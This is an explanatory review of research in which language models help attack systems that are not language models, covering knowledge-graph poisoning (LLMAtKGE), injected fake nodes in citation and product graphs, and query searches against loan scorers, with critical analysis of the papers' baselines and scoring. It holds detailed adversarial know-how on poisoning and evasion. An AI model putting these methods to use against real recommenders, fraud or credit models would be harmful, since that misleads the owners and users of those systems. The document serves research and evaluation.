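# Language Models as Black-Box Attackers on Systems That Are Not Language Models

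## How a language model can attack a model it cannot inspect

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, usually small change to the model's data that causes the model to give a wrong answer. In 2004 two research groups constructed messages that evaded the simple classifiers in spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers fooled neural networks that classify images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024.

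More recently, researchers have used large language models to do part of the attacker's work. A person describes the data of the system under attack (the target), and the language model (the attacker model) proposes a harmful change to that data. The target may sort the nodes of a graph, recommend films, steer a simulated car or flag malware, but it does not generate text. Many targets are structured predictors, which means that their input or output is made up of related parts, as in a table or a set of linked facts, rather than free text. The attacker model cannot read the target's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

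### Choosing an edit within a budget

Let f be the target, x an input and y the correct output. The attacker looks for an edit δ that solves the following problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to cost(δ) ≤ B and x + δ being valid

Here L measures the target's error and B is the edit budget, the largest change the attacker may make, such as one fact, two links or twenty fake users. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target gives the wrong output the attacker chose beforehand. For images, the size of a change is normally measured as a numerical distance. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard definition, in which an adversarial example is any input within a small distance ε of the original that the classifier gets wrong.

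Images suit gradient-based attacks well because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly. An attacker who has the target's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, changes the image in a single step, moving each pixel's value in the direction that increases the error.

Facts, links and program instructions are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by small amounts. Gradients can still suggest which link to add, but they estimate the effect of adding a fraction of a link, which is impossible. The attacker therefore has to compare a great many separate candidates. *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on Books-History, a graph of 41,551 Amazon titles. For any one book in that graph, there are about 41,500 possible links and roughly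 860 million ways to choose two of them.

Many candidates are also impossible. In a table of loan applications, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and nobody can change their date of birth. A program with one altered byte may no longer run. Two studies of network-security data, summarised by NIST, found that attacks designed for continuous inputs produced examples that could not occur in practice. A small number of edits can also change the meaning of an input substantially. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single cell, but a model that then rejects the application has not made a mistake.

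In an evasion attack, the target is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker changes its input. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the data the target learns from. This makes the optimisation harder, because the target f now depends on the change δ. To measure the effect of deleting one training example exactly, the attacker would have to retrain a model without it, and do the same for every other candidate. In practice, attackers estimate which training examples support a given prediction and train only to check the result.

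### What "black-box" leaves open

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can be divided into four levels of access. An attacker with the parameters can compute gradients directly (a white-box attack). An attacker with the training data, or very similar data, can build an imitation of the target. An attacker with query access can send inputs and observe outputs, which may be confidence scores for every class or just the winning label. An attacker at the lowest level has none of these and must choose changes without feedback from the target. An attacker may also have more than one kind of access, such as both training data and queries.

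Authors apply "black-box" to nearly everything below the first level. NIST reserves the term for attackers who have at most query access and no other information about training, and classifies an attacker who has data distributed like the training data as "gray-box". Several attacks by language models would count as gray-box under this definition. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack on knowledge graphs as black-box, although the attack picks a fact out of the target's own training set. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the target's architecture, parameters and text encoder from the attacker but provides the whole graph and its texts. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" to mean that the target returns only a label for each query.

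Papers have used "black-box" inconsistently since at least 2017. That year, *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* used the term for an attacker with both labelled data and query access, and "blind" for one with only the data. *Beware the Black-Box*, a 2020 work on recent defences, counted even an attacker with all the training data as black-box. The meaning of "strict" also varies. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a strict black-box attacker collects input–output pairs from the target without knowing the training distribution. In the strict setting of Lyu and colleagues, the attacker knows the true labels of a small set of nodes outside the target's training set and trains a model on them.

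How often a black-box attack succeeds depends heavily on what the target returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 such attacks on image classifiers, sorts them by whether the attacker could query the target, what the target returned, how much data the attacker had, and how closely that data resembled the target's. It reports that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack that received only labels succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, while attacks that received full confidence scores almost always succeeded.

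### Queries and surrogates

Before language models, attackers without access to the target's parameters had two main methods, one of which was to search with queries. Where the target returns scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input in many directions and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. Where it returns only labels, the attacker can look for the boundary between two answers. For example, a procedure for tables by Kazoom and colleagues makes larger and larger valid changes until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last input that kept its label and the first that lost it. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the answer wrong. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent. The drawback of any such search is that queries cost money, run into rate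 limits and may alert the target's owner.

An attacker can also use a surrogate, a substitute model that it can inspect. It runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the real target, hoping that the attack transfers. *Defense That Attacks*, a 2025 study of such transfer, allowed the attacker no queries to the target while preparing the attack. In other work, the attacker first queries the target and trains the surrogate on its answers. Transfer succeeds when the two models have learned similar decision boundaries, and it weakens as those boundaries differ more. Lyu and colleagues found that two earlier graph attacks were much less successful when the surrogate was trained on different data from the target. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) presents an attack that inserts new nodes into graphs. For targets the attacker cannot inspect, it queries the target directly instead of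 using a surrogate, and the paper reports that this was more effective and took less computation.

### What the language model contributes

Both routes operate on numbers. A language model can instead start from the names and descriptions attached to the data, so it can rank plausible edits before the attacker queries the target. For example, it can compare the title of a research paper with those of its neighbours in a citation graph and pick the neighbour closest in subject. An attacker may reasonably guess that the target relies on that link. Chen and colleagues' method calls the attacker model twice per node, at an average cost of about $0.0009.

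The ranking remains a guess, because it follows the relatedness of words and topics, and the target may depend on something else entirely. An attack with no queries and no data file may still draw on much of the target's data through the attacker model's prior knowledge, meaning whatever it learned before it received the task. Suya and colleagues argue that anyone who attacks with a pretrained model, trained on data similar to the target's, implicitly uses that overlap. They had image models in mind, but the point also applies to a language model that was trained on the encyclopaedia used to build the target's training set.

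In the published cases the language model does one of three jobs.

A language model can attack a model it cannot inspect by choosing an edit from a list. Suppose a travel site runs a model that fills gaps in a collection of facts about towns, and the model correctly predicts that the town of Arden lies on the river Loe. The attacker model receives eight training facts that mention Arden and selects one to delete: "Arden's mill draws its water from the Loe". The list, called the candidate set, matters as much as the choice. Li and colleagues found that a language model with too many options switches back and forth between them and can run out of space for its reasoning. They therefore use other programs to shorten the list first, so a good choice is partly due to this filtering.

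The language model may write new content for the attack. For example, a bookshop's model might sort books into genres, partly by which ones customers buy together. To get a history of lighthouses classified as gardening, the language model writes a description of an invented book about hedges for windy coasts, and the attacker links the two books through fake purchases. The description has to differ enough from the lighthouse book's to mislead the bookshop's model, but still pass as an ordinary catalogue entry.

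The language model may instead design a procedure that another program runs. For example, to attack a bank's model that scores loan applications, it could write a short program without handling any applications itself. The program raises one declared figure by one per cent, queries the bank's model, and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries the next figure. The program makes thousands of queries, and the language model may use the results to write a second version. Kazoom and colleagues devised their search themselves, whereas here the language model devises it. This job depends more on knowledge of search methods than on knowledge of loans, and it requires many queries, which the other two jobs can avoid.

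### Measures and baselines

Studies mostly report either the target's loss of accuracy or the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. The same result can give different figures. Suppose a target classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly before an attack and 50 afterwards, and the 20 it first got wrong stay wrong. Accuracy has dropped by 30 percentage points, or 37.5 per cent of its starting value. The success rate is 37.5 per cent if only the 80 nodes it first classified correctly count as attempts, and 50 per cent if all 100 do. Lyu and colleagues divide the number of misclassified nodes by the number of attacked nodes, so a target's ordinary mistakes count as successes unless the experimenters remove them beforehand.

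Chen and colleagues mix percentage-point drops with relative ones. Their 52 per cent fall on a citation graph matches a difference in percentage points, from 77.7 to 25.2, while the 76.3 per cent in their abstract is a relative fall, from 71.9 to 17.0. The target in the second test was itself a language model.

A drop in accuracy also needs a comparison, and the most informative one is a random attack with the same budget, because some targets are fragile enough that almost any disturbance hurts them. On Cora, a standard graph of research papers, Chen and colleagues tested a common graph network that received each paper's text as weighted word counts. Its accuracy was 85.5 per cent on the untouched graph and fell to 74.9 under a baseline labelled RND, the usual abbreviation for random edits. The full language-model attack, which changes links and text together, lowered it to 71.3. A version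 that changed only links lowered it to 78.7, so the language model's choice of links did less harm than the random baseline. Without the RND result, a reader would credit the language model with the full attack's whole 14-point drop. The full attack beat RND by a wider margin when the same kind of network received its text through a richer encoder. There, RND lowered accuracy from 87.1 to 79.0, and the full attack lowered it to 56.0.

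Ordinary random edits are too weak a control for attacks that write new content, because they do not show whether any fluent text would have worked. Lyu and colleagues therefore include a baseline in which a language model writes about the right topic at the right length, without guidance on how to mislead the target. Simple methods should also be in the comparison because real attackers use them. NIST describes an analysis of 100 web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector. The makers of these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation.

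A white-box attack gives an idea of what full access to the model would achieve, but it is not a strict upper limit. White-box methods for discrete data rely on approximations, and some of the deletions that Li and colleagues made without gradients did more damage than both of the white-box attacks they used for comparison.

Every baseline should also have the same access as the new attack. Suya and colleagues re-examined a published attack that used four surrogate models and had outperformed an older query search that used none. They gave the older search the same four surrogates. It first submitted examples made on the surrogates, then searched only where those failed. This reduced its average from 2,317 queries to 117, while the newer attack averaged 1,242.

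## Knowledge graphs: choosing the fact to remove or add

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts called triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the triple (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia) records that "feverish" and "pyrexia", the medical word for fever, are related forms. Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, so their owners train models to predict the missing facts, a task called link prediction. The model receives an incomplete triple, such as (feverish, derivationally related form, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* that such models support search engines, social networks and online shops.

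In October 2025 Li and colleagues published LLMAtKGE, an attack in which a language model picks one training fact to delete, or one false fact to add, so that the right answer drops in the ranking. They tested it on two standard graphs. WN18RR is a subset of WordNet, a database of English words and the links between them, and has 40,559 entities, 11 relations and 86,835 training triples. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a general collection of facts about subjects such as films, actors, awards and sports teams. It has fewer entities than WN18RR (14,505) but more relations (237) and more training triples (272,115).

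### How the targets score a fact

The targets are knowledge-graph embeddings. A model of this kind represents each entity and each relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and combines the three vectors of a triple into one score. Its training data are the true triples in the graph and false ones that a program makes by swapping in another entity. Training adjusts the vectors until the true triples score higher than the false ones. The four targets differ in how they combine the vectors s, r and o of the subject, relation and object:

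- TransE treats the relation as a step from the subject to the object. Its score is −‖s + r − o‖, so a triple scores well if adding r to s gives a point close to o.
- DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products: Σ sᵢrᵢoᵢ.
- ComplEx does the same with complex numbers and takes the complex conjugate of o, so that swapping the subject and the object can change the score.
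- ConvE arranges s and r as a small grid, runs a convolutional network over the grid as an image classifier would, and multiplies the result by o.

DistMult scores a triple by multiplication, which gives the same product in any order, so (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia) and (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish) always receive the same score. This matters for the attack because, if the second triple is in the training data, training on it raises the score of the first by exactly as much, as if the first were itself in the training data.

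Researchers usually measure link prediction by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. If a model ranks the correct answers to three questions first, second and tenth, its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53. A fall from first place to second therefore lowers MRR much more than a fall from ninth to tenth. Researchers also use Hits@1, the share of questions whose correct answer is ranked first, which is one third in this example.

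### What the attacker has

The attacker in LLMAtKGE has the whole training graph and a text description of each entity, but it has no access to the target's parameters and doesn't query it. For each fact under attack, it may delete or add one training triple. The experimenters then retrain the target on the altered graph and check where the correct answer ranks. Li and colleagues attacked only test triples that all four models had ranked first, so every attack started from an MRR of 1.

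The experimenters needed the models' rankings to find those triples. A real attacker who could not query the target would need some other reason to think that the target predicts a given fact correctly. The attack also assumes that the target is an embedding model, which the prompt describes as "such as ConvE".

### From the neighbours to one choice

The attack starts with the target triple's neighbours, the training triples that share an entity with it. In FB15k-237 a triple can have too many neighbours for a language model to compare, so a filter ranks them and keeps the top few. The basic semantic filter uses a language model to turn each triple into a vector. It keeps the neighbours whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the target triple's.

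Similar wording is not always a sign of useful evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, the vector for "20th United States Congress" lies closest to the one for "21st United States Congress", and not to those of the people who sat in the 20th. They therefore fine-tuned the filter's language model to use the structure of the graph as well. The training task is a true-or-false question about one triple, and each question comes with an extra input that encodes the triple's surroundings. The program builds this input in three steps:

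1. It gives each entity its vector from a trained TransE model. These vectors form the matrix H⁽⁰⁾.
2. It repeatedly mixes each entity's vector with those of its neighbours, using the formula H⁽ᵏ⁾ = ÃH⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Here Ã is the normalised adjacency matrix, a table of which entities are linked. After k rounds, an entity's vector carries information from entities up to k links away.
3. Small neural networks combine the results of the different rounds, with learned weights for each distance, and convert them into a form that the language model can take as input.

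The filter uses TransE vectors, and an attacker with the training graph can train its own TransE without access to anyone else's model. But the results are harder to interpret when TransE is also the target, because the filter then relies on a surrogate, a model of the same design that learned from the same data. The paper does not specify whether this surrogate was trained separately from the target. It gave little visible advantage, since the deletions damaged TransE less than any other target on WN18RR.

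A second language model then chooses from the shortlist. This is Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, according to the appendix. Li and colleagues selected it because it can reason before it answers and supports a standard format for multiple-choice questions. A Llama 3 model of the same size filters the candidates.

The prompt has four parts: an instruction to select one triple for deletion and give reasons, a worked example, the numbered candidates, and descriptions of the entities. The multiple-choice format stops the language model from proposing facts that are not in the graph. For WN18RR, the worked example concerns (telephone, verb group, call). Its sample answer recommends deleting (call, verb group, telephone), the same fact in reverse, on the grounds that ConvE and similar models rely heavily on symmetric evidence. The reasoning in the printed example supports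 candidate 1, but the answer line mistakenly gives 3.

For the triple (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), the fine-tuned filter produced these five candidates:

1. (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish)
2. (pyrectic, derivationally related form, pyrexia)
3. (pyrexia, derivationally related form, pyrectic)
4. (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia)
5. (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom)

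The attacker model chose the first candidate. According to its explanation, the two directions of the relation reinforce each other, so deleting one makes the target less confident in the other. It rejected the other candidates because they did not bear directly on the link between the two words. The basic semantic filter had produced the same five triples but ranked the reverse fact third, so in this case the fine-tuning changed only their order.

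### Four attacks for comparison

Li and colleagues compared their attack with random edits and four earlier methods, two of which also work without the target's parameters.

The program AnyBURL learns logical rules from a knowledge graph. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes how the program samples paths through the graph and replaces the names on them with variables. For instance, it generalizes the facts that Alice lives in the Netherlands and that the language of the Netherlands is Dutch into a pattern linking people, places and languages. Each rule has a confidence, the fraction of its predictions that are correct.

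*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) turned this program into an attack. For each target triple, the attack finds the most confident rule that predicts the triple from the training data, then deletes the fact the rule depends on, or one of them at random if there are two. In one example, the target triple gives the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro's nationality as Japanese. The most confident rule infers nationality from place of birth, with a confidence of 0.76, so the attack deletes either the fact that she was born in Tokyo or the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. Rule learning takes 100 seconds for a whole graph, and each attack after that takes about 0.05 seconds. The method uses no language model and no knowledge from outside the graph.

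*Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the other competing black-box method, PLM-Attack. A pretrained language model encodes the meaning of triples, random walks capture the structure of the graph, and the attack uses both to identify the most influential triples. It produces no written explanation. Li and colleagues treat it as their main competitor because it has the same access as their own method and also relies on a language model.

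Two white-box attacks complete the comparison. The "direct" attack comes from *Data Poisoning Attack Against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) and edits facts about the target triple's entities in order to shift their vectors. The other uses influence functions, which Bhardwaj and colleagues applied to knowledge graphs. For a target triple z and a training triple x, it computes

influence(z, x) = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

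where g is the gradient of the model's loss on a triple and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training set. The result estimates, without any retraining, how much the prediction of z would suffer if the model had trained without x.

### Results for deletions

The table gives the MRR that Li and colleagues report after one deletion per target triple. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

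| Attack | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| AnyBURL | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
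| Direct (white-box) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Influence functions (white-box) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE did more damage than any other attack to DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. Only 14 per cent of the correct answers still ranked first for DistMult (Hits@1 of 0.14). Its MRR fell to 0.21, which implies that the remaining answers had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.08, equivalent to roughly twelfth place. The two rival black-box attacks had already lowered the MRR to 0.29, so LLMAtKGE's lead over them is much smaller than its lead over random deletion.

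TransE was harder to attack. LLMAtKGE lowered its MRR to 0.66, while AnyBURL lowered it to 0.54. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are poorly suited to attacking models that add vectors, as TransE does, because the transformer design behind most language models compares vectors by multiplication. This may be part of the reason, but it cannot be all of it, because TransE also held up better against a method that uses no language model. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, influence functions left TransE at 0.71 on WN18RR while bringing the other three targets below 0.30.

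The table's white-box result for influence functions against ConvE on WN18RR is doubtful. The attack leaves ConvE at 0.86, no better than random deletion, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues reported 0.22 for the same method, target and graph. The two studies attacked different sets of triples, so their results need not match exactly, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. LLMAtKGE's 0.14 is still lower than 0.22, though it does not show that a language model can far outdo an attacker who has the target's parameters.

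The comparison also lacks a simple attack that needs no more access than LLMAtKGE. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that they could skip the influence calculation and delete the neighbour whose vector was most similar to the target triple's. This lowered DistMult's score to 0.25 on WN18RR and 0.56 on FB15k-237. They took the vectors from the target model, but an attacker with the full training graph could train its own DistMult model and use those vectors. If the results carried over, this attack would come close to LLMAtKGE on WN18RR and clearly beat it on FB15k-237.

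### Why FB15k-237 seems to resist

On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.65, while random deletion lowered it to 0.66. One reason LLMAtKGE did little better than random deletion is that the graph contains a lot of overlapping evidence. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues calculate in *When Confidence Turns Against You* that FB15k-237 has about 21.3 facts per entity, compared with 2.3 in WN18RR. When Betz and colleagues deleted the best evidence for Sawashiro's nationality, the graph still recorded that she lived in Tokyo and was a Japanese voice actor. Rules can infer her nationality from either fact.

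In WN18RR, a single reverse fact often supports the whole prediction. Betz and colleagues give the example of (breakable, related form, break), which follows from (break, related form, breakable) by a rule with a confidence of 0.92. They add that the choice of targets exaggerates the effect, because experimenters attack only facts that the model ranks first in both directions, and many of these have their reverse in the training data. LLMAtKGE requires first place under all four models, a stricter condition that probably favours such facts even more. Li and colleagues also suggest that their language model had already learned much of WordNet's vocabulary, but AnyBURL, which had not, shows a similar gap between the two graphs.

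Much of the apparent damage on FB15k-237 may come from the scoring rather than the attacks. Many link-prediction questions have several correct answers, so the scoring program normally removes the other known answers before it ranks the one under test. Betz and colleagues found that, after an attack, the code from the 2021 study dropped the deleted triples and every non-target test triple from the list of known answers. Correct answers that the program would normally remove then stayed in the ranking and could push the target down. With no attack or retraining, this change lowered ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 from 1 to 0.756. With an attack and retraining as well, the MRR was 0.619, so the scoring change caused almost two thirds of the fall.

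Betz and colleagues then kept the list fixed and averaged the results over five runs. Retraining ComplEx on the unchanged FB15k-237 data gave an MRR of 0.853, because each training run produces a slightly different model. The best deletion attack lowered the MRR to 0.814, while random deletion gave 0.873, higher than retraining without deletions. The attacks had a clear effect on WN18RR, where retraining alone gave ComplEx an MRR of 0.981 and the best deletions reduced it to 0.272.

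Li and colleagues do not say which version of the scoring they used, but their figures resemble the older ones. Their random deletions left DistMult at 0.66 on FB15k-237. The 2021 study also reported 0.66, while the corrected scoring gives 0.869. If LLMAtKGE's results rest on the older method, most of the fall on FB15k-237 would have appeared without any attack. The table gives one figure for each case, with no range over repeated runs, so the 0.01 difference between LLMAtKGE and random deletion on DistMult is too small to interpret.

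### Adding a false fact

To add a fact, LLMAtKGE takes an influential training triple and replaces one of its entities with another from the graph. Any entity could in principle serve as the replacement, so a second kind of filter shortens the list. It starts with entities that are two or three links away from the target triple's subject or object, and ranks them by three measures of how central they are:

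- PageRank measures how often a random walk through the graph arrives at an entity.
- Betweenness measures how often an entity lies on the shortest path between two others.
- Closeness measures how short an entity's average distance to the others is.

The filter then merges the top entities from each ranking. With 30 from each, the merged list averages 46 entities on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237.

In the fever example, the list included "disorder", "flaw", "obligation" and "unfitness". The attacker model chose "unfitness", which made the false fact (unfitness, derivationally related form, feverish). According to the explanation, this link should mislead the target because "unfitness" is close in meaning to being unwell, but its adjective is "unfit".

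DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so training on the false fact also raises the score of (feverish, derivationally related form, unfitness), and "unfitness" becomes a competing answer to the original question. But the true reverse fact remains in the training data and still supports "pyrexia", whereas a deletion would remove that support. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak effect of additions on WN18RR, where the choice of centrality measure made little difference.

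After LLMAtKGE made one addition per target triple on WN18RR, DistMult still had an MRR of 0.92, ComplEx 0.91, ConvE 0.87 and TransE 0.81. Random additions left them at 0.97, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.82. AnyBURL, which swaps in a random entity, did more damage than LLMAtKGE to DistMult (0.86) and ComplEx (0.82). On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE left DistMult at 0.67, slightly above the 0.66 for random additions. Its clearest success was against TransE on the same graph, where it lowered the MRR to 0.65 and no other attack got below 0.73.

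*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), from the group behind the influence-function attack, builds attacks around competing answers on purpose. Each attack starts with a chosen wrong answer and adds facts that would lead the target to infer it. The paper tests several kinds of inference, including symmetry, where a fact implies its reverse, and composition, where two linked facts imply a third. Symmetry worked best across all the models and graphs tested. The "unfitness" edit also relies on symmetry, although the attacker model's explanation does not mention it.

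Li and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that LLMAtKGE "consistently outperforms the strongest existing baselines" among black-box attacks. They cover 16 combinations of graph and target across deletions and additions, and a lower MRR means a stronger attack. LLMAtKGE had the lowest MRR of the black-box attacks in eight combinations, tied for lowest in one and was beaten in seven. Its MRR was lower than PLM-Attack's in 12 of the 16, the exceptions being the deletions and additions against DistMult and ComplEx on FB15k-237. Compared with AnyBURL, its MRR was lower in nine, equal in two and higher in five.

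### The prompt and the filter

Li and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt for deletions on WN18RR. All of them contained the instruction and the candidates, but the worked example and the entity descriptions varied. The table again gives the MRR after the attack.

| Prompt | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Descriptions only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
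| Example only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Example and descriptions | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Adding descriptions without an example weakened the attack on every target. On DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, that version of the prompt did worse than both AnyBURL and PLM-Attack. Descriptions may draw the model's attention to what words mean, whereas the most useful clue on this graph is that a candidate repeats the target triple in reverse. Li and colleagues instead suggest that descriptions had little benefit because the language model probably knew them already and the filter had already used them.

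The example helped against the same three target models. It also reveals much of the answer, since it shows the deletion of a reverse fact and explains why that should work. On a graph where many target facts depend on their reverse facts, this comes close to giving the language model a rule. Even without the example, the attack was stronger than PLM-Attack on three of the four target models, all but TransE, so the language model did not need the example to choose well. Li and colleagues did not compare the attack with a program that deletes the reverse fact whenever there is one and otherwise takes the filter's first candidate, which would have been a useful control.

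The main results for LLMAtKGE come from two different prompts. The figures for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match the prompt with only the example, while those for TransE match the full prompt, which has the example and descriptions. These are the prompts that worked best on each target, and an attacker without feedback from the target could not select them this way. If the full prompt were used for every target, the results on DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE would be slightly weaker, at 0.22, 0.23 and 0.16, but would still beat the rivals. The result on TransE would be 0.73, the same as random deletion, if every target were attacked using only the example.

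The length of the shortlist also affected the result. On FB15k-237, a list of five candidates left both DistMult and ComplEx at 0.70, which means the attack did less damage than random deletion. A list of ten lowered DistMult to 0.65 and ComplEx to 0.63, the figures in the main results. With 30 candidates, DistMult fell to 0.64, but ComplEx rose to 0.65. The five neighbours closest in meaning evidently left out some of the more damaging choices.

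Li and colleagues tested the filter without the attacker model, using the triple it ranked first as the answer. Fine-tuning on the graph's structure made these choices more damaging in most cases, especially on WN18RR. Adding entity descriptions to the filter's input increased the damage much further on WN18RR but hardly at all on FB15k-237. By contrast, descriptions had weakened the attack when they were given to the attacker model without an example. The paper shows the filter-only results in a chart, separately from those of the full attack, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker model's choice added. In the fever example it added nothing, because the filter had already ranked the reverse fact first.

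### What the explanations explain

Li and colleagues present the written explanations as a main advantage over earlier attacks. They illustrate the explanations with individual cases but did not test whether the attacks did damage for the stated reasons. A fall in rank after a deletion is some evidence that the deleted fact mattered, but it does not confirm the reason given for choosing that fact. The attacker model never sees the target, so its explanation can only be a prediction about how the target works.

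The fever example shows that a good choice can come with faulty reasoning. In WN18RR, "hypernym" links a word to a more general one. The explanation correctly gives the meaning of (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) as hyperpyrexia being a kind of pyrexia. It then reverses (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom), as if a symptom were a kind of pyrexia, and suggests that the fact may be wrong. The mistake made no difference here because the attacker model rejected both candidates.

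The rules that AnyBURL finds are easier to check than the language model's explanations, because anyone can recompute a rule's confidence from the graph, and the rule identifies the exact facts on which a prediction should depend. Betz and colleagues looked for other evidence behind a prediction by running several deletion attacks in succession, each time excluding the facts already deleted. Researchers could test the language model's explanations in a similar way. For each target triple, they could delete the candidates one at a time, retrain after each deletion, and see whether the facts the model rejected do less damage than the one it chose. With five candidates per triple, this would take five times as many deletions as the original attack.

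## Graph neural networks: rewriting the text and links of nodes

In the knowledge-graph attacks, the language model could only choose from a list. It has more to change in a text-attributed graph, where every node has a text attached. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper with a title and an abstract, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. An attacker can alter the links, rewrite the texts, or add new nodes with their own texts.

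The targets in this section are mostly graph neural networks that sort nodes into classes, such as research fields or product categories.

### How the network classifies a node

An encoder first turns each node's text into a list of numbers, the node's features. The network then mixes these features with those of the neighbouring nodes. In a common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), one layer computes

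h′ᵥ = σ(W Σᵤ aᵥᵤ hᵤ)

where hᵤ holds the current features of node u, and the sum covers node v and its neighbours. The weights aᵥᵤ depend on how many links the nodes have, the network learns the matrix W in training, and σ is a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero. After two layers, a node's numbers also depend on its neighbours' neighbours. The last layer gives a score for each class.

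Suppose paper A cites paper B, and paper C has no link to either. The encoder produces two features for each paper, the shares of its vocabulary that relate to neural networks and to genetics. A has (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.8, 0.2) and C has (0.2, 0.8). A simple graph network averages A's features with those of its neighbour, B, and picks the topic with the larger average. The averages are (0.85, 0.15), so the network correctly classifies A as a neural networks paper.

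An attacker who replaces the link to B with a link to C changes the average to (0.55, 0.45), and the answer stays correct. If the attacker instead only rewrites A's title so that A's features become (0.6, 0.4), the average with B is (0.7, 0.3) and the answer is still correct. If the attacker makes both changes, the average is (0.4, 0.6) and the network assigns A to genetics.

### ATAG-LLM: writing the text of new nodes

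Many attackers cannot edit other people's entries but can add their own, such as a fake product or a worthless paper. Older injection attacks computed the best features for the new node without specifying what text would produce them. *Intruding with Words* (2024) tried several ways to generate that text. Converting the computed features back into text gave nearly unreadable sentences. Asking a language model directly for misleading text gave readable sentences that, according to the paper's slides, were weak attacks. Its compromise, WTGIA, uses ordinary optimisation to decide which words the new text should contain or avoid, and uses the language model only to turn that list into prose.

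ATAG-LLM (Lyu et al., June 2025) has the language model generate the content. The attacker has the graph and the labels of a small set of nodes. The prompt asks for a text that differs from the target node's text but stays within a set topic and category, so that it does not look out of place. The attack relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Adding a neighbour from a different field makes the target's neighbours weaker evidence of its class.

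The remaining steps use ordinary code, which compares the texts to estimate how much each candidate would disrupt homophily. This avoids much of the computation needed to train surrogates. The code also selects where to attach the new node, using a method that identifies the parts of the graph on which a prediction depends. Lyu and colleagues report that ATAG-LLM beat earlier attacks, including those that set the features directly, on two graphs.

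Injection has limited effect because an injected node's features are averaged with those of the target and its genuine neighbours. In the example of papers A and B, if the attacker links a new paper with features (0.1, 0.9) to A and changes nothing else, the average over the three papers is (0.6, 0.4), and A keeps its class. A second such paper would change A's class. If A had ten genuine neighbours, one injected paper would supply only a twelfth of the average.

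### BadGraph: two links and a title

Chen and colleagues presented BadGraph, an evasion attack, in March 2026. The attacker has the graph and its texts but knows nothing about the target model and does not query it. For each node under attack, the attacker can delete one link, add one link and rewrite the text. The texts are paper titles in two of the three test graphs and product names in the third.

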